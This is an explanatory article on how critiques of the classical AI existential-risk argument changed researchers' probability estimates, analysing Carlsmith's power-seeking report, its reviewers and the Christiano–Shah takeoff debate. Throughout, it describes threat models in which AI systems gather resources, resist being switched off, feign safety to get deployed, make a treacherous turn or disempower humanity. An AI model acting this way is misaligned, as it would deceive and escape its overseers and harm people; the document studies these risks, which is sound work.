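# How criticism of the classical AI risk argument affected safety researchers' own probabilities of catastrophe, 2018–2022

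## The classical argument, its critics within the field, and what the probabilities refer to

AI safety is a field of research that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. Many of its members worry most about an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes futures where people survive but permanently lose any real say in what happens. Between 2018 and 2022, a good number of researchers in the field said in interviews, reports and anonymous surveys how probable they thought such a catastrophe was. In the same years, some of them criticized the argument that had brought many people into the field. It is hard to establish whether those who gave up parts of the argument also became less pessimistic, because no survey of the period asked the same people for their probabilities twice, and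 the published estimates were often answers to different questions.

### The classical argument

Two writers did most to develop the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gave the fullest statement of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) compress the argument into three steps and admit that this loses some nuance. The version below has five steps so that each disputed premise stands alone, and the three premises that critics revised most heavily are in italics.

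1. *Fast takeoff.* A single AI system passes within a short time from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and can then dominate the rest of the world.
2. *Goal-directedness.* The system chooses its actions for their effect on the world, so as to bring about some particular outcome.
3. Almost any outcome is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so the system gathers resources and resists attempts to switch it off. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence.
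4. *Value fragility.* Human values are intricate and hard to write down, and if so capable a system pursues a goal that differs from them even slightly, the future will contain almost nothing of value.
5. Unless the designers get the goal right at the first attempt, building the system therefore ends in existential catastrophe.

Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, to answer the objection that a very intelligent machine would also become wise. The usual illustration is a paperclip factory. In the version that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, told a London audience, the factory's owner receives a superintelligent machine on his doorstep and types in "maximize paperclip production". The machine then takes over the world's resources to make paperclips, and nobody can stop it. In *How sure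 are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Garfinkel presented the story as a classic toy example of the concern and said it was unclear how much evidence such thought experiments provide.

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far more capable than that. According to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first completes a doubling within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval. Burden and colleagues point out that progress could also look very fast while being continuous, that is, without sudden large jumps.

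Bostrom's book relies on the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities more than on any other disputed premise. While at the Future of Humanity Institute, Tom Adamczewski found that several of Bostrom's claims depend on it. These include the claim that a single system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination, and the claim that designers cannot solve the problem by trial and error, because they could not recover from the first serious failure. The assumption also supports the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its overseers once it is strong enough to win. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) concluded that the assumption underlies Bostrom's view that catastrophe is likely rather than merely possible.

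Goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, describes a goal-directed system as one "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". A program that plans for years towards a single end is much more goal-directed than one that answers a question and stops. Yudkowsky and others had supported the premise with coherence arguments, which start from the losses that an agent with inconsistent preferences would suffer. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defended a version of that reasoning against critics within the field, so the premise had both supporters and doubters among people who criticised other parts of the case.

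Value fragility is the premise that even a small error in specifying human values would ruin everything. People easily confuse it with the milder claim that human values are complicated, but one can accept that nobody will ever write those values down exactly and still deny the premise.

### Critics who worked on the problem themselves

A premise-level critique is an objection to one step of the argument and leaves the conclusion open. The main ones from people who worked on AI safety or its governance were these:

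- 2018: Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a gradual takeoff is the likelier kind.
- 2018: Garfinkel, in his London talk, doubted that the standard disaster story maps onto machine learning as people practise it.
- 2018: Rohin Shah, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argued that coherence theorems alone do not show that AI will pursue goals.
- 2019: Eric Drexler, of the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI may take the form of many services with bounded tasks.
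- 2020: Garfinkel criticised the classical argument at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.
- 2020: Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, restated the case for risk in terms closer to modern machine learning.
- 2022: Grace published a set of counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI.

These critics were not trying to close the field down. Garfinkel told his audience that none of his concerns was decisive and that AI safety and governance were still "head and shoulders" above most areas a person might work in. He complained that the published record consisted of a single book, some essays by Yudkowsky and a handful of shorter pieces, and that very little of it had been criticized in detail.

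By 2019 observers had noted a change in the arguments people in the field used. Adamczewski described a move towards arguments about gradual loss of control, misuse and war, and Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six distinct arguments among the attendees of a single conference. Garfinkel later said, in an online discussion of his podcast interview, that Christiano's post seemed to have been "pretty influential" in shifting views. That is one well-placed person's impression, and it concerns views about takeoff, which a researcher can change without changing their estimate of catastrophe.

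The two histories of the argument differ on whether these criticisms should have changed researchers' probabilities of catastrophe. If Adamczewski is right that the sudden jump underlies the judgement that catastrophe is likely, a person who stops believing in the jump should become more hopeful, unless another argument supports the same estimate. Burden and colleagues think the objection leaves the case about as strong as before, because other writers have described plausible scenarios in which progress is gradual and misaligned AI still ruins the future. They also cite Christiano's own remark that gradual progress is not clearly less dangerous. But a plausible scenario shows only that catastrophe does not require a jump, not that it is equally probable without one. Adamczewski also observed that the newer arguments generally came with less detail than the old one. Neither account settles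 whether or how a reasonable person's estimate should have changed, which is why the researchers' actual estimates matter.

### Why two estimates may not be comparable

An estimate is the probability its author gives to a particular event, within a time limit and under certain conditions. Authors do not always state these details.

A probability of catastrophe may refer to extinction or to the wider category of existential catastrophe, whose boundaries are unclear. Christiano and Grace both described scenarios in which human values gradually lose prominence, and on Adamczewski's reading both appeared to be agnostic about whether such harms count as existential risks. Two people could therefore agree entirely about what such a future would be like but disagree about whether to count it as an existential catastrophe.

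The estimates also differ in which causes of catastrophe they count. Some cover only misalignment, in which an AI system's behaviour departs from what the people responsible for it want. Others cover any catastrophe that AI helps to cause, including through war or deliberate misuse. The time limit is commonly 2070 or 2100, though many speakers give none. The 5% figure that Burden and colleagues cite as the product of the most rigorous evaluation to date covers only the period to 2070.

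Estimates also depend on how much more safety work the speaker assumes others will do. An estimate that assumes no more work will usually be higher than one that assumes the likely amount, and the gap will be widest for people who think the work is effective. Finally, some speakers report their own view of the arguments, while others first adjust for the opinions of people they respect. In that same discussion of his interview, a questioner asked Garfinkel whether everyone had "just deferred to everyone else" on AI risk. He felt that something had gone wrong but was not sure what. When people defer heavily to others, a critique may change their own view of the arguments but barely change the probability they give in public.

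Take an invented researcher, Maria, who holds one settled view of the future and answers honestly whatever anyone asks her.

| Question | Maria's answer |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from any AI cause, no time limit | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, no time limit | 12% |
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2100 | 9% |
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 | 5% |
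| Human extinction from misaligned AI, no time limit | 4% |
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, no time limit, if all safety work stopped today | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from any AI cause, no time limit, after she gives weight to more optimistic colleagues | 10% |

Her answers range from 4% to 25%, though her views have not changed. Someone who read the 25% in a 2018 interview and the 5% in a 2021 report would wrongly conclude that the criticism had made her far more hopeful.

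Some of these differences affect the probability in a known direction. Extinction cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe, misalignment alone cannot be more probable than all AI causes together, and an earlier deadline cannot raise the figure. So if one researcher gives 10% for extinction by 2070 and another gives 5% for existential catastrophe from any AI cause at any time, the first is more pessimistic, provided that both make the same assumptions about safety work and deference. Adjusting for other people's opinions can move an estimate either up or down, because it pulls the estimate toward theirs.

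A scenario share is the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one has occurred, came about by a particular route. Maria's share for misalignment is 60%, because misalignment accounts for 12 of her 20 percentage points. A scenario share can look like an estimate of risk, but someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand could give the same share as Maria.

### Three things that could have happened to the numbers

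Suppose Maria's 20% consists of 10 points for sudden takeover by a single system, 2 for a slower loss of control to many misaligned systems, and 8 for war and misuse. She then spends a year reading the critics. This might affect her numbers in any of three ways.

| | Sudden takeover | Slower loss of control | War and misuse | Total | Share of sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 2% | 8% | 20% | 50% |
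| The total fell | 3% | 2% | 8% | 13% | 23% |
| The total was reattributed | 3% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| The number did not respond | 10% | 2% | 8% | 20% | 50% |

When the total falls, Maria has concluded that the classical scenario is less likely and has found no other route to catastrophe to replace it. Reattribution moves probability from one route to others while the total stays about the same. This can be sensible, because if no system suddenly takes over the world, humanity survives to face slower dangers, and some of the probability once assigned to sudden takeover shifts to them.

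It can also be a rationalisation, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. Garfinkel called it "justification drift" when a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, and he thought this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* offered a more innocent explanation, that the early proponents may have believed the other arguments all along but emphasised some over others. The same commenter thought that the less innocent explanations would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. In Maria's case, the test is whether she had reasons for raising the slower routes from 10 points to 17, or raised them because 20% felt right.

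A researcher's probability may also stay the same after such criticism for several reasons. Maria may have found the critics unconvincing. Or she may have agreed with them but kept her figure because it had always rested on her colleagues' opinions or on a general unease about powerful technology.

Telling the three outcomes apart requires both the total probability and its breakdown by route, from the same person at two dates. Maria's total is 20% both when she reattributes the risk and when she ignores the critics, and her share for sudden takeover drops steeply both when her total falls and when the risk moves to other routes. Sources from the period tend to give either the total or the breakdown. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which questioned 75 AI safety and governance specialists in August 2020, asked for the probability of each route on the assumption that a catastrophe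 had already occurred, so its published figures give the shares but not the total.

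## How doubt about one premise changes a total: Carlsmith's calculation and its reviewers

When an author shows how an estimate was calculated, readers can see how much doubt about one step changes the total. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe from misaligned AI into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. Carlsmith was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and he wrote after most of the main criticisms of the classical argument had appeared. He names Shah, Drexler and Garfinkel among the people whose objections he meant to take into account. He relies less than Bostrom did on a sudden jump in capabilities or on one system dominating the world, and he avoids describing AI systems as maximisers of a utility function.

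### The six premises and their product

Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them.

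| Premise | Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
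| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% for Timelines on his own forecast, which draws on other research at Open Philanthropy, and he does not argue for it in the report. For Incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful in many kinds of work. The remaining 20% mostly covers the chance that collections of specialised systems will do that work instead, much as Drexler had proposed.

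Carlsmith was more torn about Alignment difficulty. Developers who use machine learning select systems for how they behave and do not directly control the systems' objectives. But fifty years is a long time to make progress, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could also pretend to be safe to get deployed, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that only systems with certain incentives would show, and he expected developers to watch for it.

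Carlsmith thought that if the first three premises hold, the less responsible developers would probably take the risk, so he gave High-impact failures 65%. But he also expected smaller accidents to give warning first, and he thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale. The threshold for these failures is a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from the end of human control. He therefore gave Disempowerment only 40%, and he thought the outcome especially uncertain if takeoff is slow. He admitted that he had not thought very much about Catastrophe.

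Each of the three disputed premises of the classical argument affects more than one row of this table, and none has its own row. Doubts about fast takeoff mostly affect High-impact failures and Disempowerment, since a slower takeoff gives people more time to notice trouble and respond. Doubts about goal-directedness affect the first three rows, and doubts about value fragility affect Alignment difficulty and Catastrophe. So a critic who rejected one of the classical premises outright would lower some of Carlsmith's probabilities but would not have to set any to zero.

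Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact total. He got about 1% using his lowest plausible values for every premise, and about 40% using his highest. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also called the total a lower bound, because an AI system could seize power without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

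### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve allowed it to publish their reviews. It asked reviewers, in a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, for only "a loose sense" of how likely each claim was. The table gives their answers in per cent, from the most to the least pessimistic. The product is the six answers multiplied together, and the last column is the reviewer's own overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070.

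| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Own overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
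| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 1.7 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
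| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | none | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The median of the twelve overall figures lies between 2% and 3.5%, a little below Carlsmith's 5%. But the range is very wide, and the lowest figures result from a few very small answers. Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment difficulty and 0.5% for Disempowerment together divide the total by 200,000. The anonymous computer scientist may have misread the Catastrophe premise.

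Wallace and the anonymous engineer both reached a total of 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but would be very dangerous if developers could not align them. The engineer was confident that they would arrive, and equally confident that people would correct the systems' failures before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

Garfinkel was already a critic of the classical argument, so his row is the best available indication of how much such criticism might change an estimate. His total is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's. Each total is the product of the probabilities assigned to the premises, so the ratio between the totals is the product of the ratios for each premise.

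| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Carlsmith divided by Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Total | 5.1% | 0.4% | 12.7 |

Alignment difficulty contributes the most, followed by Timelines. The two men differ only mildly on each of the last three premises, but those differences multiply to a factor of 2.2, as much as their large disagreement over Timelines.

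The Timelines factor reflects the 2070 deadline and is a poor measure of how dangerous the systems would be. If both men were certain that the systems would be feasible by 2070 and kept their other answers, Carlsmith's total would be 7.9% and Garfinkel's 1.35%. Their different views of the danger therefore account for a gap closer to sixfold than thirteenfold.

If Carlsmith accepted Garfinkel's 15% for Alignment difficulty and changed nothing else, his total would drop from 5.1% to 1.9%. If Garfinkel accepted Carlsmith's 40% instead, his total would rise from 0.4% to 1.1%. Both totals change by a factor of 2.7, but Carlsmith's moves by 3.2 percentage points and Garfinkel's by only 0.7. Doubting one more premise lowers the total by fewer percentage points for people who already doubt the others.

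The 0.4% may not have been Garfinkel's real estimate. He was surprised that the product was so small, and said afterwards that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the large number of steps might have lowered it. Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% is likewise well above the 44% that his six answers imply. Garfinkel had also told Open Philanthropy that he was unsure which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment. He could see a case either way for a world run by emulated human minds, as in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Some of the spread in that column may therefore come from reviewers having different outcomes in mind.

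### The objection that long chains give low answers

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the method had produced Carlsmith's low total. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) called this the multi-stage fallacy. People like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability of around a half. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected little more than the number of steps.

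He thought that the probabilities should approach certainty along the chain. If the first one or two surprising steps come true, they probably share a cause that also makes the later steps likely. Someone who gives 40% to Disempowerment may not have properly imagined a world in which the four earlier premises are already true.

Soares tried the method on himself. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises, to which Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in all. His quick answers to the six premises came to 69%. His total was eight percentage points lower with the longer version, which is some evidence of the bias but not of a large one. Carlsmith's own total is about 5% in both versions, but he had tried to make his answers consistent, which weakens the match as evidence against the bias.

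Soares also objected that Carlsmith had listed requirements only for catastrophe, because he thought survival has requirements too. As an illustration, and not as his own view, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Someone who reasons this way will change their estimate very little after good news about one requirement. If a critic convinced them that the technical problem was certain to be easy, their probability of catastrophe would fall only to 70%.

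Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report in 2022, made a similar objection. He compared the situation to a strategy board game, where players look for positions they can expect to win from. For AI, that would mean a position where no developer will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. This is hard to reach when there are many developers, but Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to think about whether a particular system will cause a disaster. Lifland thought the right probabilities for some premises might be very high, and that people avoid giving such high numbers because they sound overconfident.

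In one of several replies, Carlsmith told Soares that some claims really do need many things to be true. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The right number of steps depends on the claim, and he thought that even the shortest honest version of the argument has about three: that advanced AI arrives by 2070, that aligning it is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure of each for largely separate reasons. How hard alignment is, for instance, probably has little to do with how soon the systems arrive.

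He was also not persuaded that survival needs all three items on Soares's list, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. He told Lifland that a full account of how things could go well would also have to cover misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI, which were outside the report's scope. But he was already thinking of raising his probability for Disempowerment, because a world that has suffered trillion-dollar failures may be about to lose control entirely.

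Carlsmith doubted that routes outside his six premises account for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, adding those routes would less than double his 5%. Treating the later premises as close to certain, as the objection also proposes, would raise the total much more. If Carlsmith kept his first three answers and adopted Soares's last three, his total would rise to about 19%.

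### The same doubt in a chain and among several routes

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model, in which catastrophe requires every condition to hold, and Soares as its example of a disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough. Two researchers could give the same total probability but respond quite differently to the same criticism if they have different kinds of model in mind.

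The next table compares Carlsmith's chain with two invented cases, each with four independent routes to catastrophe. In the first, each route has a probability of 1.3%, which gives the same 5.1% total as the chain. In the second, each route has a probability of 30%.

| | Carlsmith's chain | Four routes at 1.3% each | Four routes at 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the criticism | 5.1% | 5.1% | 76% |
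| One premise or route becomes half as likely | 2.6% | 4.5% | 71% |
| One premise or route is ruled out | 0% | 3.8% | 66% |

Halving the probability of one premise in the chain always halves the total. Halving the probability of one of the four routes lowers the total by about an eighth when the total is low, and by even less when it is high, because another route would often lead to catastrophe anyway.

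Most real views fall between these extremes, because routes tend to share premises. If all four of the 1.3% routes depend on alignment being difficult, and the researcher comes to think this half as likely, each route falls to 0.65% and the total to 2.6%, just as in the chain. Only one route depends on a sudden takeoff, whereas alignment being difficult is a premise of every route that involves misaligned AI, though not of war or deliberate misuse. Someone who believes in several routes should therefore lower their total less if they stop expecting a sudden takeoff than if they decide that alignment is easy.

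### The superforecasters

Twenty-one superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, later worked through the same six premises. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for their reviews. They first made forecasts separately, then questioned one another's answers on a shared platform, and gave their final figures in May 2023.

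| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Own overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters' median, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Once High-impact failures is included, their medians imply a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage from misaligned AI, and his answers imply 14%. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after that. They put the chance that such failures would grow into the loss of all human power at one-eighth of his figure, and most of them doubted that this loss would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded this last question as largely ethical and saw less reason to defer to forecasters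 on it.

Their overall 1% is about five times the 0.2% that results from multiplying their medians. This gap need not be a mistake, because the median of a group's totals can differ from the product of its medians. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across the board) exists by 2070. The later deadline and the added assumption both make catastrophe more likely, so the 6% does not contradict the 1%.

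The project reveals little about how criticism affected AI safety researchers. Good Judgment chose the reviewers for their forecasting record, and there is no reason to think most of them had ever held the classical view. Their answers do show that someone can consider alignment a harder problem than Carlsmith did and still arrive at a much lower total, if they trust people to contain the failures.

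### Replacing single values with distributions

Soares and Lifland thought that multiplying premises gave too low a figure, but Alex Bates, a health economist who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, thought the usual figures were too high. His *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, from October 2022, argued that people who multiply single values overlook how uncertain each value is. Bates had searched the forums for models that gave a probability for every step toward catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it.

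He then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, on a version of Carlsmith's premises without the 2070 deadline. When he treated the answers as single values, the risk came to 18.7%. He also ran 5,000 simulations, each picking one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the results. About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, while around one in twenty were 50% or higher. His headline figure for the whole set was 1.6%.

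A simpler case explains the difference. Suppose there are two premises, and for each one half of the respondents answer 10% and half answer 90%. The average answer is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. Drawing one answer at random for each premise and multiplying the two gives 1%, 9%, 9% or 81% with equal probability. These four totals still average 25%, but three of them are below 10%, because a single answer of 10% is enough to bring the total below 10%.

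So the distribution does not lower the average, and Bates acknowledged that the simple mean of his simulations stayed close to the usual estimates. He got his lower headline figure by summarising the simulations with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities more influence than an ordinary average does. In the example with two premises, this method gives about 12.5%.

The right summary depends on what the simulated totals represent. If they are possible states of the world and nobody knows which is real, someone who has to bet should use the ordinary average. If they are forecasts from different experts, there are respectable arguments for the geometric mean. Bates often described his results as worlds we might be living in, and one forum commenter asked what interpretation could justify averaging worlds that way.

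Other commenters objected that the model behind the simulations, Carlsmith's argument, is unusually conjunctive, and that taking other possible structures seriously would probably raise the estimate a good deal. Bates replied that he had used the only explicit model he could find.

He also admitted his method is very sensitive to correlations between premises. In the same example, suppose each person gives the same answer, either 10% or 90%, to both premises. If each draw takes both answers from one person, the possible totals are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Carlsmith's reviewers show some of this pattern. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland are at or above Carlsmith's value on all six premises, and Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner are at or below it on all six.

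### One answer from each reviewer

The same pattern makes it hard to tell from the reviewers' table how criticism affected their estimates. Each reviewer answered once, most of them after the main criticisms were in print. Garfinkel's review contains no figure from before he began to doubt the classical argument, so his 0.4% could be the result of those doubts or close to what he had always believed. Carlsmith's own estimate rose to above 10% by May 2022, whereas adopting Garfinkel's 15% would have lowered it to 1.9%.

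Garfinkel's answers lean the same way across premises, and there are two possible explanations. Doubts about the classical argument may have made him less worried about AI in general and so lowered several of his answers, in which case the factor of 2.7 for Alignment difficulty understates how much the criticism lowered his total. Or he may have been relatively unworried from the start and found the criticisms convincing for that reason, in which case they may have changed his total very little.

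## Gradual takeoff and the estimates of Christiano and Shah

Someone who doubts that takeoff will be sudden has reason to lower their probability of catastrophe only if they think a gradual takeoff would be safer. Paul Christiano did much to persuade the field that takeoff would probably be gradual. In a 2019 interview, Rohin Shah explained why this would make catastrophe less likely and said how worried he would be if takeoff were sudden.

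### Whether takeoff will be gradual

Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff speeds* argues that, as with other technologies, before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at something, such as improving AI, someone will build one that is moderately good at it. People would already be using the earlier system to do research and make money, so the world would be changing very quickly before any system was far beyond human ability.

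Human evolution is the usual counterexample to gradual takeoff. Human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation, which suggests that a small change in design can produce a huge jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so he expected them to find such gains earlier and in smaller steps.

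Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether takeoff would be gradual in written conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that economic growth would speed up smoothly before very powerful AI arrived. He argued that regulation and other bottlenecks could stop capable AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine, and that output might grow at ordinary rates until some system was powerful enough to get around these obstacles. Christiano thought abrupt advances mostly happen in fields where few people are investing, and he expected AI to be crowded and well funded long before it became dangerous.

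Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events they disagreed about. But Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. If this were the only evidence, someone who had been evenly split between the two views should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. However, it is weak evidence about takeoff, because an ability can arrive earlier than forecast without a sudden jump in capability.

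### How a gradual takeoff could make AI safer

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah argued that a gradual takeoff lets people correct AI systems as they go. His reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. AI systems become more capable by degrees, so some of them misbehave while they are still too weak to cause extinction.
2. Developers notice the misbehaviour and recognise it as a problem.
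3. They find and fix its cause, and do not just suppress the symptom and redeploy the system.
4. The fix still works on the next, somewhat more capable system.
5. Eventually the systems are capable enough to help people with the problems that come after.

For the last step, Shah was thinking of systems about ten times as intelligent as humans, though he called this a terrible way to define the target. If takeoff is sudden, the first step fails, which prevents the later ones.

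Shah's evidence for the middle steps was research on fairness. Once someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly, a great deal of work on the problem followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers pay attention to visible failures. It is much weaker evidence that they remove the causes, or that companies would stop using a profitable system during the search for those causes.

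### Where the correction could fail

Shah himself thought that if misaligned AI caused extinction, it would almost certainly do so through deception. If an AI made the kind of treacherous turn Bostrom described, developers would see none of the small failures that the argument relies on beforehand.

Shah replied that weaker systems should also attempt deception, and do it badly. He said he would be very surprised if nobody caught an AI deceiving people before an AI's deception killed everyone. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, suggested that developers might see a clumsy deception and mistake it for an ordinary malfunction in unfamiliar conditions. Shah found this strange, since an AI deliberately hiding information should prompt an investigation, but he admitted he had no particular argument to rule it out.

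Another danger is that developers will fix problems only superficially, and Shah expected others to disagree with him most on this point. He guessed they would cite methods such as neural architecture search, in which researchers use computing power to find designs that work without necessarily understanding why. In a newsletter summary of the interviews, Shah described MIRI as expecting trial and error to produce only solutions that *appear* to work. On that view, a long series of small failures could lead developers to hide the problem more effectively. Shah said he did not know why his intuitions differed from those of the pessimists, and the disagreement remained unresolved in the exchange.

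Competition might also push developers to deploy systems they know to be faulty. Shah thought racing was a bad trade for everyone, because going a little faster brings a little more power but also a little more risk of extinction, which would kill the winner too. He said he would worry more if some competitors did not believe in the danger, or if a small lead could bring a decisive advantage. The first condition is easy to imagine, since Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed enormously after reading the same report. A company whose leaders agreed with the most optimistic reviewers would see little reason to slow down.

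Correction also does less to prevent a slow loss of control, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems until they have no real say in it. Developers might never have a single malfunction to notice and repair. Christiano had described such a future in *What failure looks like*, and Shah agreed that it could happen without any deception.

### The 2019 interviews

Shah's interview was one of a series in which AI Impacts spoke to five prominent, relatively optimistic researchers from inside and outside the field: Christiano, Shah, Adam Gleave, Ernest Davis and Robin Hanson (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). Because AI Impacts chose them for their optimism, their estimates are weak evidence of what a typical safety researcher believed in 2019.

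Shah, Christiano and Gleave gave the numbers below. Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future, and many people who fund or carry out AI safety research are longtermists.

| Researcher | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | about 90% | Advanced AI does not cause human extinction by working against humans, even if longtermists do nothing more |
| Shah | about 70% | "Doom" if takeoff is sudden |
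| Christiano | about 10% | The share of the future's expected value that AI risk removes |
| Christiano | about 5% | The same share, if longtermists make a concerted effort |
| Gleave | about 10% | The safety problem is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position would have it |

This table yields three figures of about 10% (the complement of Shah's 90%, Christiano's loss of value and Gleave's difficulty), but they measure different things. Gleave estimated the chance that any AI design not built on mathematical principles would be unsafe, which is not a probability of catastrophe. If all such designs were unsafe, people might still avoid disaster by not building them. If some were safe, the problem would be easier, but people could still fail to solve it.

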